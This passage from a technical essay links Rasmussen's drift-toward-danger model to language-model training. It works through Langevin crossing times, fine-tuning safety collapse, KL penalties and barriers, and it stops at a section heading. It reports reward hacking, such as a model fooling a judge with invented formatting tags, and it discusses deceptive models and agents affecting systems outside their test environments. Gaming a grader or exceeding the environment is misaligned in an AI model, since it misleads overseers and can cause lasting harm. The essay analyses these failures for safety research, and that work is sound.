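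Rasmussen's figure implies this condition, though he does not state it. Suppose its three boundaries form a triangle, and the cost and effort gradients push with equal strength directly away from economic failure and overwork. Their sum then always has a component toward the safety boundary. If each push has strength 1, this component is cos α + cos β, where α and β are the triangle's angles at the two ends of the safety boundary. It is positive because α + β is less than 180 degrees.

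A real company has more options than a two-dimensional diagram can show. A light on the bridge showing whether the bow doors were closed would save somebody a walk to the car deck and make the ship safer. Installing it would follow the effort gradient away from the safety boundary. Predicting migration toward the boundary therefore requires a reason why cheaper and easier ways of working tend to be more dangerous.

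### Random directions in a large space

Such a reason matters even more for a learner, because its space has so many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is the fraction of a step in one direction that is also movement in the other. In a space with d dimensions, the squared cosines between a direction and d perpendicular axes sum to 1, so for a random direction each averages 1/d. The cosine's average absolute value is close to √(2/(πd)).

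With a billion parameters, a step of length 1 in a random direction moves the learner an average of about 0.000025 toward or away from a given flat boundary, with equal probability. In a plane the average is 0.64, so a drawing on paper makes a large chance movement toward the boundary look far more likely than it is.

Real gradients are not random, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this calculation offers false reassurance. The paper studies fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning on harmless material such as mathematics tutoring can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even though the new task has no obvious connection with safety.

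Part of the answer may be that safety depends on many directions. If k of the d directions matter, on average k/d of a random step's squared length lies along them. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety behaviour collapse. If 3 percent of all directions were sensitive, the part of a random step along them would be about 17 percent of the step's length (the square root of 0.03), which is no longer negligible.

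They mainly argue that curvature can turn the training path toward directions to which safety is sensitive, even if the first step avoids them. Suppose the loss for the tutoring task is −x − cxy, where moving along x improves the tutoring and y is one of the sensitive directions. At the starting point (0, 0), the slope along y is zero, so the first small step doesn't affect safety. As x grows, the slope along y becomes −cx, and y changes at the rate cx. Early in training x is about t, so y is about ct²/2. If safety is best at y = 0 and gets worse by ½λy², the damage is about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

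Springer and colleagues prove that early damage grows at least in proportion to t⁴ under three conditions: safety depends sharply on a small set of directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts with almost no component along them, and curvature connects the gradient to those directions. In the example, the last condition means c is not zero. They describe the damage as inevitable under these conditions, but c could be tiny for the same reason a random cosine is tiny. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the connection is in a real model, although they also report experiments in support of their account.

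The sign of c makes no difference in this example because Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at the best possible point for safety, so moving in either direction along y does harm. In Rasmussen's model, by contrast, the safety boundary is on only one side of the operating point, so a push the other way would move the operating point farther from danger.

Researchers had also attributed the damage to conflict, since a few training examples might have gradients that directly oppose the parameters' safety-relevant directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) concludes that such conflict is enough to cause the collapse but not necessary. On its account, fine-tuning mainly alters late parts of the network. The model still represents what makes a request harmful, but that representation no longer reliably leads to a refusal. A developer who checks the training data for opposing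 gradients can therefore miss the problem.

### Why pressure tends to point toward danger

For organisations, the reason is mostly economic. Safety work takes time and money, and managers can measure that cost now. Its benefits are harder to see because they tend to come much later and mostly consist of accidents that do not happen. When money or time is short, managers are therefore tempted to cut safety work first. Marais (2005) develops this argument in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

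Suppose a check costs €100 per sailing and leaving it out creates a one-in-50,000 chance of an accident that costs €10 million. The expected loss from leaving it out is €200 per sailing, so following the long-run slope means keeping the check. But a manager who drops it saves €100,000 over a year of 1,000 sailings and has about a 98 percent chance of seeing no accident, so in nearly every year the accounts will show a saving.

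If the chance of an accident were one in 100, the manager would see about ten accidents a year and would quickly bring the check back. In Marais's model, cutting safety work beyond some point no longer improves performance, because accidents become frequent enough to hurt it even in the short term. The gradient then points back toward safety. For a rare but disastrous accident, the safety boundary may lie well before that point.

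Marais describes other pressures that push an organisation back from the boundary, but they tend to fade. A serious accident makes safety urgent until people stop thinking about it, and the effect of an inspection can wear off before the next one. Cost pressure is more constant. During construction of the International Space Station, NASA gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of one module.

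Marais argues, however, that more resources or a better design can allow an organisation to improve both safety and performance. Some cuts in safety work also add little danger. In her example, a car's fuel lines do not need daily checks because a car that loses power usually harms nobody, while an aircraft's fuel lines need frequent ones. The economic argument makes p · n > 0 likely where safety work is expensive and its benefit is hard to see, but it does not show that the condition holds for every saving.

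The same reason applies to a learner if safe behaviour uses something the loss penalises and does nothing to lower the loss in return. The unmeasured check in the earlier example is such a case, because dropping it lowers the loss whenever tokens are penalised. But a company eventually pays for its accidents, whatever its managers measured, while a learner's gradient turns back toward safety only if the harm affects the loss.

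### Downhill, level or uphill

For a learner, the direction condition depends on the loss on either side of the boundary. Suppose a model writes programs, and the unsafe set is the set of parameters at which those programs often contain a security flaw. If the flawed programs are shorter, the reward penalises length, and no test checks for the flaw, then the loss is lower in the unsafe set. Training then moves toward that set, and removing the noise would not prevent this.

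If the flawed and the sound programs earn exactly the same reward, the gradient does not push the learner toward either. Where the learner ends up then depends on its starting point, on noise and on whatever else training changes through the shared parameters. In the fine-tuning example, the gradient along y was zero at the start, and curvature then made it nonzero.

If a test reliably detects the flaw and removes the reward, the loss is higher in the unsafe set than at the optimum. A learner at the optimum can then enter the unsafe set only through noise, and the probability that it does depends on the size of this difference in loss, called the energy gap.

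Whether an unsafe set is uphill or downhill depends on where the learner is. The set can be uphill from the optimum but downhill from the starting point, so a learner may pass through it on the way to a safe result.

### How long does a crossing take?

In the simplest calculation, a particle moves in one dimension, starting at a wall it cannot pass, a distance b from the safety boundary. It moves toward the boundary at an average velocity v, with Brownian noise of strength σ. If v is negative, the slope pushes the particle back toward the wall. On Rasmussen's map the wall would be the opposite limit, such as economic failure, although a company that goes bankrupt does not rebound as the particle does.

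The comparison needs the wall. *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (2010) notes that without a slope, the first-passage time has no finite mean if nothing stops the particle from wandering off the other way. With a wall, the particle is certain to reach the boundary in a finite time, as *Dynamical diversity and metastability in a hindered granular column near jamming* explains for the same arrangement.

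To find the average time, let τ(x) be the mean time still to go when the particle is at distance x from the wall. During a short time dt, the particle moves by v dt plus a random amount with variance σ² dt. The mean time still to go must fall by dt on average, which gives

(σ²/2)τ″ + vτ′ = −1

At the boundary τ is zero. At the wall its slope τ′ is zero, because the wall sends the particle back. The solution for a particle that starts at the wall is

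T = b/v − (σ²/2v²)(1 − e^(−2vb/σ²))

The first term of T, b/v, is the time the journey would take at speed v without noise. The second term corrects for noise and the wall. When v is zero, T becomes b²/σ². When v is negative, the exponent 2|v|b/σ² is positive, and the exponential soon outweighs the other terms.

The following table applies the formula to invented numbers. The first column of times is for a boundary 10 units away and σ² = 1. Each of the other two columns changes either the distance or the noise.

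| Push on the particle | Mean time, b = 10 | Mean time, b = 20 | Mean time, b = 10 with σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 toward the boundary | 57 | 151 | 37 |
| None | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.1 away from it | 219 | 2,480 | 72 |
| 0.5 away from it | 44,000 | 970 million | 570 |

With a push of 0.1 toward the boundary and no noise, the particle would take 100 units of time to reach it. Noise shortens this to 57 on average, because the wall limits how far the particle can fall back. With noise but no push, the particle still reaches the boundary in 100 units on average, so an organisation that wasn't migrating toward the boundary would still be unsafe if its random movements were large enough.

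The value of a safety margin depends on the direction of the push. Doubling the distance multiplies the time to reach the boundary by less than 3 with a push toward it, by 4 with no push, and by about 22,000 with a push of 0.5 directed away from it. *Phase transitions in time complexity of Brownian circuits* (2025) describes the same pattern in computing circuits that run on random motion. For long distances, the time grows in proportion to the distance when the push helps the movement, with the square of the distance when there is no push, and exponentially when the push opposes the movement.

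Noise also matters most when the slope points to safety. Doubling the noise variance shortens the time to crossing by about a third in the first row of the table and by almost 99 percent in the last. Cook and Rasmussen's advice to keep the movements of the operating point small would therefore help most where the gradients already push away from danger. Where the gradients push steadily toward the boundary, small movements only delay the crossing.

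Even when the average crossing time is long, a single run can cross the boundary early. When the push is strongly away from the boundary, the particle makes many excursions toward it, each with a small chance of crossing, so crossing times vary widely between runs. In the case with a mean of 44,000 units, about one run in 100 crosses within the first 440.

The exponent in the formula is a scaled energy gap. A push of 0.5 away from the boundary over 10 units makes the loss at the boundary 5 higher than at the wall, so with σ² = 1 the exponent is 2 × 5 = 10. The same quantity determines how rare a high-loss position is in the long-run distribution for Langevin dynamics.

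### A bound on unsafe training

In July 2026, Oberman used this equation to set limits on the probability that training is in an unsafe set. He was motivated by a safety case for the Scientist AI, a proposed system that makes predictions but does not act on its own. He considers all of training because a run that ends safely could have been unsafe earlier.

The main results depend on strong assumptions. Training follows the Langevin equation in continuous time, with noise of equal strength in every direction. The loss has a single minimum, and its curvature in every direction lies between two positive numbers, m and M. The minimum is safe, and every unsafe setting has a loss higher by at least Δ, the energy gap. Oberman says these assumptions describe fine-tuning or the late phase of training, when the learner is already in one valley. Some of his results also hold for bumpier losses, usually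 with a slower approach to the long-run distribution.

Oberman gives two bounds for the end of training. When the noise is large, the long-run distribution spreads over a huge volume in a space with many dimensions, so an unsafe set of limited volume holds a share of the probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of parameters, d. The energy gap lowers that share further by a factor of e^(−2Δ/σ²).

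This result depends heavily on the shape of the unsafe set. Consider a bowl-shaped loss and call a setting unsafe if its first parameter is more than three standard deviations above the optimum. The probability of an unsafe setting is then 0.00135 whether the model has one parameter or a billion, because the other parameters make no difference. Oberman restricts the exponential result to sets whose volume does not grow with d in a way that cancels it, and gives sets defined by a few parameters as an example. That example seems mistaken, because the unsafe set here depends on only one parameter and does not become rarer as d grows.

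The other bound covers small noise and depends mainly on the energy gap. It helps only if the gap exceeds dMσ²/(4m). With a billion parameters and equal curvature in every direction, the gap has to be more than 250 million times σ². The noise adds σ²/4 per parameter to the loss on average, so the total over a billion parameters can exceed a gap that would be large for one parameter. The condition is easier to meet if the noise per parameter is very small, as it can be with a low learning rate and large batches.

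During training the probability may be much higher than at the end. Let q be the long-run probability of the unsafe set, and let C measure how far the starting distribution is from the long-run one. Oberman proves that the probability of being in the unsafe set at time t is at most

q + √(Cq) e^(−mt)

The second term shrinks as the starting point has less effect on the run. With q = 0.00003, C = 100 and m = 1, it falls to q after about 7.5 units of time, and from then on the probability is at most 0.00006. Oberman calls the period before that point the burn-in.

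In a large model the burn-in for this bound can be very long, because it can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, d. Oberman's formula for the burn-in contains the term Ad/(4m), where A depends on the noise and the curvature. If A is 1 and the model has a billion parameters, this term alone is 250 million/m units of time. Each unit contains 1/η updates, and gradient descent on such a loss is stable only if η is below 2/M, so the term amounts to at least 125 million updates, compared with the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. A run may settle long before the burn-in ends, but during the burn-in the bound can exceed 1, in which case it excludes nothing.

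Oberman shows with a small example that this gap in the guarantee can be real. The loss is x²/2, σ² is 2, and each run starts at x = 10. The unsafe set is the interval from 4 to 6. In the long run, the position follows a standard bell curve around zero, so the probability of being in the unsafe set is about 0.00003. But the average position moves from 10 toward 0 and reaches 5 after about 0.69 units of time. At that moment, about 75 percent of the runs are in the unsafe set, which is about 24,000 times the long-run probability.

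This happens because the unsafe set lies downhill from the starting point, even though it lies uphill from the optimum. In one dimension, every run that gets from 10 to the region near 0 passes through the unsafe interval. In many dimensions, a path has more room to go around the set, but the problem can still be severe. For certain thin unsafe sets, Oberman calculates a temporary increase, relative to the starting probability, that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The absolute probability may still be small if the set covers a tiny range of directions.

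The choice of starting point can limit the problem. If the starting distribution is at most ten times as dense as the long-run distribution everywhere, the probability of being in the unsafe set never exceeds ten times its long-run value. There is no such bound for a run that starts at one exact point, as a standard run of plain SGD does, although a developer who chooses the initial parameters at random could treat the possible starts as a distribution.

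### Failures that the loss cannot see

The energy gap matters more to the conclusion than any of these refinements, and Oberman assumes it rather than deriving it. He says that a deceptive model with a low loss would violate the assumption, and that no argument of this kind covers such a model. In the safety case, a separate guardrail on the system's outputs has to deal with failures that the loss cannot distinguish from good behaviour.

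Assuming an energy gap for an organisation would mean assuming that every dangerous way of working is more expensive or more laborious than the best safe one. Rasmussen starts from nearly the opposite observation, that breaching one defence often saves effort and has no visible effect. If his cost and effort gradients came from a single loss function, the unsafe region would lie downhill, at least until accidents became frequent.

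His pessimism and Oberman's optimism can therefore both follow from dx = −∇L(x) dt + σ dW. The first and last rows of the table above have the same noise and distance and differ only in the push, yet the mean time rises from 57 to 44,000. Applying either conclusion to a particular learner requires knowing how the loss changes between its present behaviour and the unsafe behaviour.

Oberman also says that his equation rules out reward hacking "by construction". He reasons that the parameters respond only to the loss and to noise that is independent of everything else. Replacing one goal with another that gives the same loss does not change the probability of any training path, so training cannot steer the parameters toward a goal that the loss does not reflect.

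That excludes only part of what "reward hacking" usually covers. The term normally means earning a high measured reward through behaviour that the designers did not want. The behaviour need not be hidden from the training process, because the measured reward favours it. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for dirt that its camera no longer detects, so that covering the camera earns the full reward at once. The loss is then lowest where the robot covers its camera, and the Langevin equation leads there like any other descent. The assumption of a safe minimum with an energy gap around it does exclude this case. Later evidence about trained agents bears on how often that assumption fails.

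Oberman applies the same remark to mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own. The equation rules out a built-in bias toward such a model over another with the same loss. But it describes only how the parameters move, and a low-loss region could still contain models with unwanted goals. If those models filled most of the low-loss volume, the long-run distribution would favour them even without such a bias.

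### Crossings that end the process and crossings that do not

Oberman's bounds apply to the probability of being in the unsafe set at a given moment, so a run that enters the set and leaves again counts only while it is inside. This measure is sensible for parameters on an isolated computer, because developers can discard what happened during training and use only the final version, or go back to an earlier copy if they notice a problem.

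A ferry can capsize the first time it crosses the safety boundary, and Rasmussen ties accidents to such irreversible crossings. The relevant quantity is therefore the time until the first crossing, called the first-passage time, which can be much more worrying than the long-run probability of being in the unsafe region. *Before the First Bond* (2026), a paper on how cells begin to take in particles, gives an integral for the mean first-passage time on a slope of any shape. In Oberman's example, the integral gives a mean of about 2,000 time units for a run that starts at the optimum to reach the unsafe interval. Such a run spends only 0.003 percent of its time there in the long run, but it has a good chance of entering at least once within a few thousand units.

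In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions may cross a boundary too. Many agents learn in a simulator, which divides experience into episodes and returns to a starting state after each one, so a simulated ferry can sink in one episode and sail in the next. This reset can reverse the slope that the learner follows.

Suppose each episode is one sailing of a ferry. The usual procedure earns a reward of 1. A shortcut earns 1.2, but one time in ten the ferry sinks and the reward is 0. The shortcut earns 1.08 on average, so training makes it more likely. A company with one ferry and no way to replace it would average nine completed sailings with the shortcut before losing it, for an average total reward of 10.8. The usual procedure would earn 1,000 over 1,000 sailings.

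The designers could make the simulator more like the company's situation by letting an episode last for up to 1,000 sailings and ending it if the ferry sinks. The lost sailings would then lower the total reward, so gradient descent would lead away from the unsafe behaviour. The designers can therefore change the direction of the gradient by redefining an episode, even if they leave the reward for each sailing unchanged.

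The reward may also directly favour crossing the safety boundary. If the simulator rewards leaving the berth on time, a ferry that leaves with its doors open can get more reward than one that waits to close them, whatever happens a minute later. Each rewarded crossing of the boundary makes another more likely. In Rasmussen's model, an accident can stop the work and bring in investigators, whereas training continues past the boundary.

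A reset restores only what the simulator controls. In several cases in 2026, agents in training or testing affected real computer systems outside their test environments, and restarting an episode does not undo such effects. A low long-run probability of unsafe behaviour is therefore not enough for an agent with access to real systems, because it may do lasting harm the first time it crosses the safety boundary.

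## Do penalties on a learner act like Rasmussen's counter-gradient?

In Rasmussen's 1997 figure, an arrow pointing away from the safety boundary represents campaigns for a "safety culture". These campaigns can create a counter-gradient to the pressure for cost-effectiveness and help maintain the margin. Rasmussen expects the effort to be never-ending, because it "only works as long as it acts as a continuous pressure" against the demands of the work. Cook and Rasmussen add that a counter-gradient is hard to sustain, especially while a system appears to be running well.

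The closest equivalent to Rasmussen's counter-gradient in training is a penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the learner moves in a direction the developers don't want. The penalty leaves the original gradient in place and adds a second one, and the learner follows their sum.

### A push that grows with distance

Suppose a learner's position on a line is x, and the unsafe set begins at x = 10. The reward pushes the learner toward it with constant strength a. The developers add ½βx² to the loss, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of this term is βx, so it pushes back harder the farther the learner gets from zero. With Brownian noise of strength σ = 1, the learner follows

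dx = (a − βx) dt + dW

The two pushes cancel at x = a/β, and the noise makes the learner fluctuate around that point with a long-run variance of 1/(2β). If a = 1 and β = 0.2, the learner centres on 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6 and spends about 0.08 percent of its time past the boundary. If a doubles, the centre moves to the boundary at 10 and the share rises to 50 percent. The developers would have to raise β to about 0.33 to bring the share back to 0.08 percent.

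The penalty therefore sets no fixed limit, because the point where it balances the pressure moves whenever the pressure changes. A campaign of constant strength would be even more fragile. If it pushed back with a strength of 0.8 against a pressure of 1, the operating point would keep moving toward the boundary at a fifth of its former speed.

Rasmussen's remark about continuous pressure holds for this equation. With the penalty in place, a learner that starts at 5 takes about 670 units of time on average to first reach the boundary. If the developers remove the penalty and the reward keeps pushing, it takes 5 units.

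The equation does not capture Rasmussen's expectation that people will adapt to some safety improvements in a way that cancels them. If engineers widen the gap between normal operation and loss of control, workers will very likely use the extra room. In the example, the learner stays around 5 when the boundary moves from 10 to 15, because the boundary does not appear in its equation. It would use the extra room only if the change also altered its loss, for instance by lowering the penalty for failures in a simulator.

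### Charging for changes in behaviour

Language models have no single line along which to measure x, so developers usually penalise changes in behaviour instead. They compare the current policy π with a reference policy π₀, often a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

where the sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL. For small changes in the parameters, the KL is approximately ½(θ − θ₀)ᵀF(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ are the reference's parameters and F is the same Fisher information matrix that defines the natural gradient. Close to the reference, the KL penalty therefore is a quadratic penalty like the one above, with distance measured by behaviour.

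Farther away, we can work out where training would end if it converged fully. Define a policy

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r in the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel:

E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the same identity. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

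Suppose the reference takes an unwanted action with probability 0.001, and this action earns 1 more reward than the alternative. The optimum multiplies the action's odds by exp(1/β), which raises its probability to 0.7 percent at β = 0.5, 13 percent at β = 0.2 and 96 percent at β = 0.1. Because the formula contains only the ratio r/β, doubling the reward advantage has the same effect as halving β. At β = 0.2, an advantage of 0.5 would raise the probability to only 1.2 percent, while an advantage of 2 would raise it to 96 percent. Developers who don't know how much reward an unwanted action could earn can't tell which β would keep it rare.

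The penalty is also lopsided. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this form of KL penalizes a policy for producing responses that are unlikely under the reference, but not for failing to produce responses that the reference would have given. A policy that always takes an action the reference gave a probability of 0.001 has a KL of log 1,000, or 6.9, while a policy that drops a check the reference performed half the time has a KL of only log 2, or 0.69. At β = 0.1, dropping the check is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than 0.07. The penalty is thus much better at discouraging strange new behaviour than at preserving an occasional safeguard, and Rasmussen worried about the loss of safeguards.

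The KL penalty resists all changes from the reference policy, including improvements, whereas a safety campaign is aimed at safety. If the reference policy is already unsafe, the penalty helps keep the learner unsafe.

### Moving the reference

In Cook and Rasmussen's account of the marginal boundary, an organisation goes a little past its own limit, has no accident, and adjusts the limit to include the new practice. Some developers similarly move the reference policy during training. They train for a while, replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the current one, and continue, so the penalty then measures change from that copy.

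Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this does to the optimum. Each round that fully converges multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so k rounds multiply the original one by exp(kr/β). That equals a single round with the penalty strength cut to β/k. Applied to the unwanted action at β = 0.5, this gives:

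| Converged rounds | Probability of the unwanted action | KL from the reference used in that round | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.16 | 6.4 |

An engineer who monitored only the current penalty would never see a KL above 0.45, and would see it fall in the fifth round, even though the divergence from the original model rises throughout. This is a close mathematical counterpart of marginal creep, because each round stays near a moving limit.

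If the developers reset the reference after every update, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in one update but not how far it moves in total. A penalty with a fixed reference looks similar in a formula, but it restricts the total distance from the starting behaviour. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that limiting each update is a classical principle in the field, while developers commonly use a fixed reference to keep training from over-optimising a flawed reward.

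### Why developers reset it

Developers move the reference because a fixed one can stall training. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, resets the reference for this reason. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated) explains that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL dominates the objective and suppresses useful gradients.

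NVIDIA describes the technique in detail in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, in a sequence of eight runs. Between some of these runs, the engineers replaced the reference with a more recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimiser, mainly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped suddenly, and after a reset they improved again. The engineers also changed the data, the reward and the number of sampled answers along the way, so the final gains do not show what the resets contributed.

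NVIDIA's recipe nearly reverses the timing of marginal creep, in which the limit moves outward during quiet periods. Its engineers move the reference to a newer policy when training runs into trouble. This may still be a partial retreat if they choose a snapshot from before the decline. They can also return to any earlier copy they have kept, which a hospital cannot do.

NVIDIA's penalty was weak to begin with, at β = 0.0001. Under the formula for the optimum, a reward advantage of 0.001 would multiply an action's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. No real run converges that far, and NVIDIA valued the penalty mainly for stabilising training and keeping the model's answers varied. A penalty this small should not count as a safety margin just because it has the same form as one.

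Other projects have moved the reference too. *RefineFly* (2026) trains in two stages a drone that follows spoken or written directions. It uses the final policy of the first stage as the reference for the second, so that the drone keeps the navigation skills it has learned. *ARMOR* first trained a mathematics model until just before its validation scores began to fall, then made that best version the reference. Performance deteriorated rapidly under a penalty toward the original model and stagnated under a penalty toward the best version.

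### Does a moving reference make things worse?

If resets worked only by weakening the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues should have got the same results from a smaller β. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model supplied the training reward, and a second, which they treated as the true measure of quality, evaluated the results. After the number of rounds at which the formula predicts equal policies, the two approaches earned similar training reward, but the summaries from the runs with resets scored much higher with the second model. No fixed β they tried matched the resets, and neither did a β that decreased on a schedule.

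For one small model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. For the model that did best without resets, of the four tested, the share hardly changed, from 82.5 to 82.0 percent. On a second task, following general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model and worse for two.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to where the policy ends up in parameter space. When training continues after the reward has levelled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy moves to a flatter region, where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. They found that the training reward was more accurate there, so the next round starts from a better place. This complicates the comparison with marginal creep, since the formula correctly predicts how far the policy can go but not whether it goes somewhere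 bad. However, their second model measured the quality of summaries, so the result does not show that resets are harmless when safety is at stake.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a failure that looks much more like migration. Over roughly 100 to 300 steps, the training reward rises steadily while the KL from the original model climbs without limit and scores on separate test questions fall. The collection recommends keeping the original reference, because a refreshed one no longer anchors the model to its original abilities, and either raising β or stopping earlier. For models that generate images, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also uses a fixed reference to counter reward hacking, but warns that a large penalty slows learning.

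### Training without the penalty

Some developers have removed the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as recent language models trained without it, and Kimi K2 as one that kept it. The argument for removing it is that a model has to change a great deal to learn long reasoning. NVIDIA replies that this applies mainly to models that have not yet learned to write out their reasoning, and that its own model already had.

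The need for a penalty also depends on how easily the learner can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, using two kinds of reward: a fixed rule that compared the final answer with the correct one, and a small language model that judged the answer after being given the correct solution. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems in percent.

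| Training | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made the smaller model less accurate and hardly affected the larger one. With a judge and no penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5 percent before training to 1.9 percent. Ackermann and colleagues found that the smaller model, in the corresponding runs, fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, though true accuracy had peaked early. A counter-pressure helps most where the main pressure leads to bad results, as it also does in Rasmussen's model.

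The strength of the KL penalty, β, was not tuned for mathematics in these experiments, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap to the last row. Stopping training early might also have had some of the same effect as the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which a policy trained with a KL penalty earned more measured reward at the same KL from its reference, but no more true reward. It concludes that in practice the penalty often made little difference compared with stopping once the KL reached a chosen threshold.

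The gradient penalty in the last row subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length, ‖∇J‖², from the objective. It has no reference policy, so it steers training toward flat regions however far they are from the starting point. In Rasmussen's model, this would be like discouraging ways of working in which a small change brings a sudden gain. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a wrong answer if the flawed reward is flat around that answer.

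### A penalty that rises until a limit is met

All these penalties have a strength chosen in advance, so a stronger pressure can overwhelm them. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the strength during training. The developers choose a quantity to measure and a limit for it. The penalty grows while the quantity is above the limit and shrinks while it is below, though never below zero. The length penalty of Li, Ma and colleagues worked this way, rising and falling with the average length of the responses.

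Add such a multiplier, μ (mu), to the quadratic example, with the limit at x = 5:

dx = (a − βx − μ) dt + dW

dμ/dt = 0.01(x − 5)

While a = 1 and β = 0.2, the quadratic penalty holds the learner around 5, and μ stays small. When a doubles, μ begins to rise. Without noise, x climbs from 5 to about 8.7 before μ is large enough to reverse it, then returns to 5 as μ approaches 1. With noise, the long-run share of time past the boundary returns to 0.08 percent, where the fixed penalty would have allowed 50 percent. Until μ adjusts, the learner is at greater risk of crossing the boundary. A faster multiplier would bring it back sooner but could overshoot. The multiplier and the learner are opponents in the same sense as the inspector and the crew in the earlier game, and without the quadratic penalty to damp the motion, x and μ would keep oscillating.

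Organisations have partial equivalents, such as a regulator that inspects a company more often after each violation. But they rarely have a pressure that keeps increasing automatically, in proportion to a continuously measured excess, until the excess ends.

The multiplier can enforce the limit only on the quantity the developers measure. If the measurement reads 3 units too low, μ will hold the true position at 8, and the learner will spend about 10 percent of its time past the boundary. Rasmussen made the same point about industry: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." For a learner, the error may also grow during training, because the penalty rewards anything that lowers the measured value, and distorting the measurement can be easier than changing the behaviour.

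### Barriers

Another way to restrain a learner is to prevent it from crossing the boundary, which a strong enough push away from the boundary can do in theory. Suppose the push has strength k/(10 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 10. A particle with Brownian noise then never reaches the boundary if k is at least σ²/2. However, a computer moves the particle in finite steps, and one large random step can carry it across.

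Zilberstein, Segarra and Chamon (2025), in *Sampling with Shielded Langevin Monte Carlo Using Navigation Potentials*, start from a push that stays finite at the edge of a forbidden region. They explain that this push fails by itself, because noise of constant strength can still carry the particle across. Their solution is to weaken the noise as well:

dx = −∇φ(x) dt + b(x)√(2τ) dW

The function φ combines the original slope with a push away from forbidden regions, τ sets the general level of noise, and b(x) is positive in the permitted space and falls to zero at the edge. In a two-dimensional test with two circular forbidden regions, an intermediate push worked well. A very strong push drove the particle away from where it should have spent most of its time, and a very weak one let it get stuck at the edges. The fading of the noise near the edge is a precise counterpart to Cook and Rasmussen's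 advice to keep an operating point's movements small near the margin. In ordinary training, however, the noise comes from batches and sampled actions, and nothing makes it fade near an unsafe set.

To use this method, the designer also has to supply b(x), which requires knowing where the forbidden regions are. This is easy when the regions are two circles, but much harder when they are defined by a model's behavior. *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics* (2021) imposes hard constraints on neural networks during Langevin training, but they apply to the weights themselves, such as a limit on their size, so a computer can check them directly. No one has a formula for calculating how far a model with a billion parameters is from the nearest model that would deceive its users.

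Organisations use hard barriers for single acts. For example, a shipbuilder could wire a ferry so that its engines will not start while the bow doors are open. No such device limits a whole company's position, because nobody can measure that position or knows where the safety boundary lies. Rasmussen nevertheless thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries, make them visible to workers and let workers practise coping near them. He suggested that operating close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a wide margin that deteriorates under pressure. A boundary is visible to a learner in this sense only if crossing it changes a quantity that training uses.

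Even a barrier can creep if its position depends on the behaviour it restrains. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, study aircraft in which a pilot and an automatic system share the controls. A safety filter keeps the pilot's workload within limits by reducing the automatic assistance where necessary. It uses a function b that is positive while the workload is acceptable, and requires that

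db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant. The margin b can then shrink by at most a fixed proportion per unit of time, so it never falls below zero. But if the filter calculates its limits from the flight as it is actually going, faulty assistance can shift the limits along with the flight. Uzun and Yildiz therefore calculate them from a model of how the same pilot would fly with no assistance. In simulations of an F-16, this stopped the limits from moving under unsafe assistance.

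Their baseline acts as a fixed reference policy, and returning to it by switching off the assistance always satisfies the filter's conditions. A language model's reference usually lacks this guarantee, so returning to it is only as safe as the reference was.

### When training resumes without the penalty

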